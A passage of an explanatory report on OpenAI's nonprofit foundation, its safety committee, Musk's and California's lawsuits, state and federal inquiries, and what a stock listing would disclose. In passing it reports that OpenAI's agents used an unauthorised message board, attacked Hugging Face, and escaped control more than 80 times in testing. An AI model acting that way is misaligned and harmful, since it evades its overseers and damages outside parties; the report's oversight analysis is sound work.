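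OpenAI's response to concerns about insiders' dealings is mainly Sam Altman's testimony that he withdrew from key decisions. On safety, the website itself reports that OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack to ask for stronger rules, including independent audits of AI companies. OpenAI could also support an audit of its foundation, which wouldn't need a new law.

### What courts and investigators have added

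The public learned about the safety committee's delays, the size of Altman's outside holdings and Taylor's view of the nonprofit as a grantmaker through Musk's lawsuit, which he lost at trial. Kolter also confirmed that the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only a few months before the trial. For nearly five months after the restructuring, the foundation was responsible for overseeing one of the world's most valuable companies with no full-time staff of its own.

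The trial came too early for its evidence to cover the incident that most tested Kolter's committee. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026. OpenAI's agents happened to start using their unauthorised message board that same day, and they attacked Hugging Face two months later. Nobody has yet questioned him about the incident in open court.

A California lawsuit may change that. In mid-November 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, alleging that they had misled the public about their safeguards and endangered it by testing powerful models without proper oversight. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It isn't a claim that the foundation broke charity law or the memorandum.

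Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed only several further incidents in September. The figure of 80 may include minor escapes, and no court has tested it. But if it is roughly right, OpenAI revealed far more under legal pressure than it had chosen to publish.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A prosecutor has a reason to describe an opponent's answers as inadequate, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for the redactions. However, Bonta is the official entitled to meet OpenAI's leaders every three months. If he couldn't get a full list of incidents with a subpoena, outsiders shouldn't assume that those private meetings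 keep him well informed.

The lawsuit could also test the foundation's independence. Bonta's lawyers refer to the foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", although the two may have behaved very differently. If the safety committee warned the company about its tests and managers ignored the warning, the foundation's best defence would be to prove this, even though that would hurt the company. The foundation could do so with its own lawyers, but it would be much harder if the two organisations share lawyers.

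Other officials have asked questions that may produce evidence. In August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defined "OpenAI" to include the foundation and board members. That month, attorneys general from 15 states (2026) also wrote to Altman about the attack. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter with questions for OpenAI, including one about the safety committee. Ten state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

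| Inquiry | Last known step | Can it force OpenAI to answer? | What could become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Oversight Committee | Letter to Altman about conflicts of interest, May 2026 | Only with a subpoena | A report or hearing |
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena, August 2026 | Yes | Evidence used in a lawsuit |
| Senator Blumenthal | Letter, September 2026 | No | OpenAI's reply, if it sends one |
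| Federal Trade Commission | Demands for documents on safety and privacy, October 2026 | Yes | Usually little unless it brings a case |
| Request by ten states to the SEC | Request made, with no known outcome | The SEC can | The SEC's questions about the listing, with the company's answers |
| California's attorney general | Lawsuit, November 2026 | Yes | Court filings and testimony |

Most of these inquiries are about the company's safety record or Altman's investments, so the documents they produce might include nothing about how the foundation chooses its grants.

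### What a stock listing would reveal

According to Sacra, an investment research firm, OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company was aiming to list its shares by 2027, and Altman later ruled out an earlier listing because of concerns about AI safety. OpenAI made a confidential filing for the listing in June. American rules require a company to publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, so the public may have to wait until 2027 to read it.

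Besides deals with insiders, a company going public must normally file its important contracts with major shareholders, and the foundation is one of the largest. The filing could therefore include the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right and the agreement on free staff and technology. The company could black out some confidential terms. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in the filing, so the company has a strong reason to be accurate. The SEC also publishes its staff's questions and the company's replies after its review.

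A listing should also settle how much of the company the foundation owns. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the investors' money all went into new shares, it diluted the foundation's 26% stake:

26% × (852 − 122) ÷ 852 = 22.3%

At that valuation, the stake would be worth about $190 billion, while an undiluted 26% would be worth $221.5 billion. The difference is more than the foundation's whole $25 billion spending commitment.

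But securities law protects investors, who have little reason to care whether the foundation rejected a good study of chatbots and teenagers. The foundation isn't selling shares in itself, so its minutes, recusals and rejected applications could stay private after the listing.

### Eight claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Best public evidence | Kind of evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
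| The foundation controls the company | Its Class N powers in the memorandum, though it isn't known to have removed a director | Published document | The company's charter after the listing, with the foundation's votes on directors |
| The safety committee will stop a dangerous model whatever the cost | Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delays | Compelled disclosure | Committee minutes for each delay, with the expected cost to the company |
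| The committee hears about serious incidents in time | OpenAI's statement that the committee would oversee the Hugging Face investigation | Own statement | The committee's briefing papers from May to July 2026 |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Public records of their jobs and business ties | Published documents | The company board's written decision on each director |
| Dual directors put the mission first | A requirement for yearly training, with no public confirmation that it happened | Published document | Minutes and recusal records from disputes between the two organisations |
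| The company gives the foundation the staff it needs | The company's duty in the memorandum, set against testimony that the foundation hired its first full-time staff in 2026 | Published document and compelled disclosure | The support agreement, with a log of requests and refusals |
| The foundation enforces its conflict-of-interest policy | OpenAI's answer on its 2024 tax return | Own statement in a required filing | The policy and a published compliance audit |
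| Grants serve the public, whatever their effect on the company | Lists of grants and grantees | Published documents | Reviewers' scores for successful and rejected applications, with the reasons for each decision |
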